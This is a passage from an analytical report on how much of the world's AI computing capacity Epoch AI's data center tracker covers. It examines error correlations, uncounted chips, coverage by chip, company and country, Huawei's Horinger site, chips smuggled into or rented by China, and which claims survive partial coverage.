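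Even where the ownership estimates don't use site data, they have another link to D, because Epoch AI builds them from the same chip sales data that it uses for the world stock. A wrong assumption about when Google switched from one TPU model to the next can therefore affect both the numerator and the denominator.

If Epoch AI mistook TPUv6es for the older TPUv5p, Google's part of both D and T would shrink by nearly the same factor. In D, a given amount of Google's spending buys 3.0 times as much computing capacity in v6es as in v5ps. In T, a given amount of power runs 2.8 times as much capacity in v6es, since Epoch AI's sales data list 380 watts for a v6e and 540 for a v5p.

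The coverage share can be more accurate than either of the totals used to calculate it. Google had about 19% of the tracked capacity and 18% of the world stock in March. If its capacity were 36% higher in both, each total would rise by almost 7%, but the share would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A positive correlation between errors in T and D therefore narrows the interval. With a correlation of 0.3, the reconstructed interval would be about a sixth narrower on the logarithmic scale. So a positive correlation can't explain why the published interval is wider than the reconstructed one.

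Unknown chip stocks make the estimates harder to check. If both halves of the coverage share rest on the same wrong guess about TPUs, they will agree despite the error. CoreWeave's disclosures allow a better check because they include both the number of GPUs it added in 2024 and the power capacity it added for them. Nearly all of these GPUs were H100s and H200s. Epoch AI calculates 1,472 watts of IT power per GPU from the disclosures, and the tracker's method gives 1,454 watts, about 1% less.

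This test supports the conversion from power to chip counts without relying on sales or ownership data. But it covers only one generation of Nvidia servers, while the tracker also applies Nvidia-based overheads to TPUs, Trainium and Ascend chips. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity but not its GPU counts, so Epoch AI inferred the chips from Nvidia's sales mix. The 2025 chip counts therefore can't be used to check that mix independently.

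### Chips that the model doesn't count

An uncertainty interval covers only the errors that the estimator has included in the model. Epoch AI can vary the assumed price of a TPU or Broadcom's assumed profit margin and see how much the total changes. But if it has set a chip's count to zero, varying the factors that multiply that count leaves the total unchanged.

A count can also go into the total without an uncertainty range. Epoch AI says that most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, but in its January 2026 data, the interval columns are blank for Amazon's chips. Anyone who added up the published intervals would have treated the number of Trainium2s as exact, although it was almost 80% too high.

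The new Trainium2 number is much better, but Epoch AI's total for Amazon still left out Trainium3. If Epoch AI still had no Trainium3 number by December, the omission would matter more than it did in early 2026. If Amazon had shipped as much Trainium3 capacity by early September as it had Trainium2 capacity through 2025, D would be about 2.5% too low, and a coverage share calculated as 46% should be 45%.

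Chip designers that Epoch AI doesn't count at all could have a larger effect. Epoch AI doesn't correct for them in its analysis of the power used by AI data centers. If they had 10% of the world's computing capacity, the most Epoch AI thinks likely, and none of it was at tracked sites, the March share would fall from 26% to 23% and the December share from 46% to 41%.

Omitting a chip designer can only make D too low, whereas the count for an included chip could be too high or too low. If the December interval doesn't already account for missing designers, adding a range of 0% to 10% for them would lower the bottom of the interval from 30% to about 27% and leave the top at 79%. The correction would be smaller if the notebook already includes some allowance.

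Removing retired and broken chips would move the share in the other direction, but only by about a point.

Even so, chip designers missing from the count are very unlikely to bring the coverage share down to 30% on their own. Their chips would have to total about 20 million H100e, which is as much as all the counted companies had sold by the end of 2025 and almost five times the maximum under Epoch AI's 10% limit.

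## Which chips, companies and countries are missing

A tracker that covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity may cover a larger or smaller share of Google's chips or China's. The fullest published breakdown is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which describes the older database of AI supercomputers as of March 2025. Its percentages don't apply to the current tracker, but they show how uneven coverage can be.

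### Coverage by chip in 2025

The researchers compared the chips in their database with public estimates of how many had been made by the start of 2025:

| Chip | Public estimate | In the database | Published coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
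| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Other custom chips | ? | 4,000 | ? |
| Total | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

The question marks mark custom chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers found no production figures they trusted, so their total counts these chips as zero. Later estimates suggest that this made little difference. Adding Omdia's high count of 1.3 million Amazon chips would lower total coverage to about 8–11%, and Epoch AI believes that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer.

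The published range of 20–37% in the H100 row doesn't match the row's inputs. Dividing 830,000 chips by the two production estimates gives 18–33%, and the published range would require about 910,000 chips.

The total also counts slow and fast chips equally, which gives the TPUs a lot of weight. Suppose the average TPU at the time was 0.3 times as fast as an H100, between the old TPUv4 (0.14) and the TPUv6e (0.93). The database would then have covered about 14–21% of the world's capacity in H100e.

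Google's chips were hard to find because the database depended on what companies disclosed. Google mostly used its TPUs itself and had little reason to say where they were, whereas Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and gain from publicity about large installations. The researchers' automated searches also looked for Nvidia's H100, A100 and V100 by name, which may have slightly raised coverage of those chips.

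### Coverage by company and in China

For companies, the researchers used reports of how many chips, mostly H100s, each had at the end of 2024. The reports for Amazon, Google and Tencent cover only chips acquired that year.

| Company | Reported chips | In the database | Published coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
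| Google, without TPUs | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

CoreWeave's 23% comes from dividing by all 250,000 of its GPUs. Dividing by the 175,000 in the table would give 33%. The lower percentage is probably more accurate, because Epoch AI estimated from CoreWeave's later disclosures that about 240,000 of the 250,000 were H100s and H200s.

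A zero in this table can mean that the researchers knew of systems but didn't count them. Amazon had announced clusters of 20,000 H100s, but it didn't say whether each was on a single campus, so the researchers left them out. They also knew of two Tencent supercomputers but couldn't identify the chips or their performance.

The Chinese systems in the database made up 14% of China's total 16-bit computing speed in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, based on a national total from the market research firm IDC. These shares are higher than the near-zero coverage of Nvidia's chips made for China, and of ByteDance's and Tencent's chips, because many Chinese owners announce a system's speed without naming its chips. Those systems count toward these shares but are missing from both tables.

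Outsiders can't easily check the Chinese entries themselves, because Epoch AI anonymizes them in the public version of the database.

### Was the 2025 sample representative?

Despite the low coverage, the researchers called their data "broadly representative" of the split among countries and between companies and governments. They did not analyze shares by chip or company because coverage varied too much.

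The evidence is strongest for the shift from public to private ownership. Companies' share of the computing power in the database rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments publish more about their systems than companies do, so most of the missing systems probably belong to companies, and the true private share was probably higher.

The case for the country shares rests mainly on the IDC comparison, which found similar coverage in China and in the world as a whole. But "similar" here means that both were somewhere between 10% and 20%, which leaves a lot of room. To correct a ratio between two countries for uneven coverage:

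True US-to-China ratio = ratio in the database × (coverage in China / coverage in the US)

The database had 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of 7.7. If it covered 20% of US capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 3.9. If it covered 10% of US capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, the ratio would be 15. The researchers couldn't narrow this range because they found no reliable national totals for countries other than China.

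Colossus 1 alone, with about 200,000 H100e, made up almost a quarter of the US total. Without it, the ratio would have been 5.9.

The gap between the United States and China also depends on the unit. Measured by 16-bit speed, the United States had only about five times as much computing power as China, and the study's headline shares of 75% and 15% are based on this measure. The conversion to H100e does not raise the figures for systems without a known 8-bit speed, which probably lowers China's total more than the US total.

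Another check was whether the database included the machines used for the 25 largest known training runs. It had a plausible match for 12. For three of those, the only evidence of the machine was the report of the training run, and for another three the match was unconfirmed. Three of the other six are versions of Meta's Llama, which Meta presumably trained on the same one or two clusters. The database had no match for any of the three Anthropic models on the list.

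Judging by later estimates of chip ownership, the database doesn't seem to have been badly wrong about China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, or roughly 9% including smuggled chips. China's share of the 2025 database, measured in H100e, was at most 11%. The comparison is imperfect because the dates differ and ownership isn't the same as location.

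### What the current tracker misses

The current tracker depends less on disclosure, so its gaps are mostly at sites that are small, old, outside the United States or hard to recognize from above.

There could be hundreds of sites below 100 megawatts. According to the earlier estimate based on chip sales, the world's AI chips in late November 2026 needed roughly 16 to 24 gigawatts of IT power beyond the 15.1 gigawatts at tracked sites. If all of that were in 50-megawatt sites, there would be about 320 to 480 of them, compared with 100 to 150 if the missing sites averaged about 160 megawatts, as the tracked ones do.

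Epoch AI says its cooling model can't yet handle Amazon's standard buildings, because even a large one can lack visible cooling fans. It expects this design to become less viable as racks draw more power. Older halls are missing mainly by choice, because the tracker's coverage mostly starts in 2024.

The tracker's staff often have fewer permits to work with outside the United States. Nvidia's revenue suggests that these countries have a lot of capacity. About 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", mainly customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership can't show how much of that capacity the tracker has missed, because they assign chips to owners, not locations.

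The ownership estimates allow a rough comparison for a few companies. The table compares the capacity running at tracked sites on March 31, 2026 with estimated holdings at the end of 2025, to account for the usual three-month lag.

| Owner | At tracked sites | Estimated holdings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 0.94 million H100e | about 5 million | 19% |
| Amazon, two sites only | 0.90 million | about 2.3 million | 39% |
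| All owners | 4.9 million | 20.2 million | 24% |

The share of Google's computing power that the tracker covers is uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. If all of Google's tracked sites needed the 45% increase that Epoch AI later applied to its estimates for four of them, the share would be 27%, slightly above the average. Either way, the tracker covers Google far better than the older database did.

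The figure for Amazon's holdings is a rough sum of 1.1 million H100e of its own chips and about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. The Nvidia portion is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon accounts for 8% to 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue. The two sites contain Trainium chips, so most of Amazon's Nvidia chips are elsewhere, possibly in the buildings that are hard to analyze from above.

A tracker's coverage of a company can depend on whether it includes a single campus. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025, around half of what its owner Oracle had bought from Nvidia that year.

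The same comparison is useless for SpaceXAI, because Epoch AI takes the company's holdings from the tracker.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Expanding the tracker abroad involves working out which buildings hold AI chips, as Epoch AI did for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The North zone has few cooling towers, so they concluded that it is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. Including every building would have greatly overstated the campus's AI capacity.

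Four buildings in the other two zones looked complete, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the share of racks reportedly occupied in the wider Horinger area, so its site record lists 216 megawatts. Three of the four were running by August 2026, with 170 megawatts. Signs that they were running included water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around the fans in the images, which indicate that the fans were turning.

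Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100e. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which is much wider than for a typical site in the United States.

The site had about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. That share is plausible for one of China's largest AI data centers, whereas 60% would have been a warning sign. Adding this one site brought a noticeable part of the world's supply of 910Cs into the tracker.

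Three other sites bring the Chinese total to about 274,000 H100e: the campus in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which ByteDance possibly uses, the one in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and Huawei's Wuhu site. China had roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own chipmakers at the end of 2025, which would put coverage at 23%. This is too high because the site estimates are from the second half of 2026, by which time Chinese companies had acquired more chips, and because the 1.2 million excludes smuggled chips.

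### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The low end is close to the amount suggested by indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling.

Counting these chips as China's doesn't change the world total, because D already includes them as Nvidia sales. At the median, it raises China's share of the world's stock from just over 5% to roughly 9%. Coverage of the Chinese stock drops from 23% to about 15%, or to 10% at the top of the smuggling range.

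When Epoch AI subtracts smuggled chips from its totals for each owner, it assumes that CoreWeave, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the largest cloud companies kept the chips they bought. Most smuggled chips seem to have gone through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Epoch AI counts those buyers in a leftover category called "Other", where errors also tend to accumulate. In April 2026, it found that it had overstated "Other" by about 1 million H100e because it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's chips. That error was larger than the median estimate for all smuggling.

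Smuggling can also distort the estimate for a tracked site. Epoch AI assumes that VNET's campus, which has 221 megawatts of IT power, uses Huawei chips. The same power could run enough Nvidia B200s to provide about 267,000 H100e, two and a half times the 108,000 that Epoch AI lists. There is no public evidence that the campus has B200s, but satellite images wouldn't reveal them.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that remote access to foreign cloud services gives China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A tracker that sorts sites by location assigns this capacity to the host country, so its two listed sites in Malaysia would count as Malaysian even if Chinese companies rented every chip in them. China's share therefore depends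 heavily on whether a tracker counts chips by location, owner or user.

### Which claims survive partial coverage

A tracker can support a claim about the world's largest site even when it misses most of the world's capacity. When the tracker covered 26% of that capacity, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* argued that the data included most of the record-holding sites from 2024 through 2028. Epoch's staff look for the largest sites first, and such sites are hard to hide.

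Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center, with 1.475 million H100e. An unlisted data center of that size with Nvidia chips would need more than a gigawatt of IT power. Google is the company most likely to have a larger one, because it owns more AI computing capacity than any other company but none of the five largest listed sites, and its newest chips need less power for the same speed. But even if Google had filled both its Columbus and New Albany sites with TPUv7s, and Epoch AI counted them as one, they would have only about 1.42 million H100e.

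Horinger is also much smaller than Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye put its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which fell to 5.5% after Epoch AI revised its figure for Colossus 2. Even at the top of its interval, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Whether Horinger is larger than VNET's campus is much less certain, because the gap between their estimates is small compared with the uncertainty.

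National shares are different, because the missing sites could be anywhere. Let c be the coverage share and s a country's share of the tracked capacity. With no assumptions about the missing part, and accurate estimates for the tracked part:

c × s ≤ country's true share ≤ c × s + (1 − c)

If the United States has 75% of the tracked capacity, its true share of world capacity could be anywhere from 11% to 96% at 15% coverage, or from 35% to 89% at 46% coverage. The extremes are implausible because they put all the missing capacity either outside the United States or inside it. But quoting 75% as the world share assumes that the missing sites are distributed like the tracked ones, and the tracker's lower size limit abroad is one reason to doubt that.

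The tracker can't provide an independent estimate of the world's total stock either. Dividing tracked capacity by the coverage share returns the sales-based total that Epoch AI used to calculate the share. On its own, tracked capacity gives only a minimum for the world total, and even that minimum could be too high if Epoch AI has overestimated the capacity of the sites.

Epoch AI's tracker covered roughly 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide as of November 2025, but a TechSpot article gave that figure as the share missing from the data, in a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities. A reader who believed that the 2.5 million H100e in the tracker were 85% of the world's stock would put the total at 2.9 million, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate at the time.
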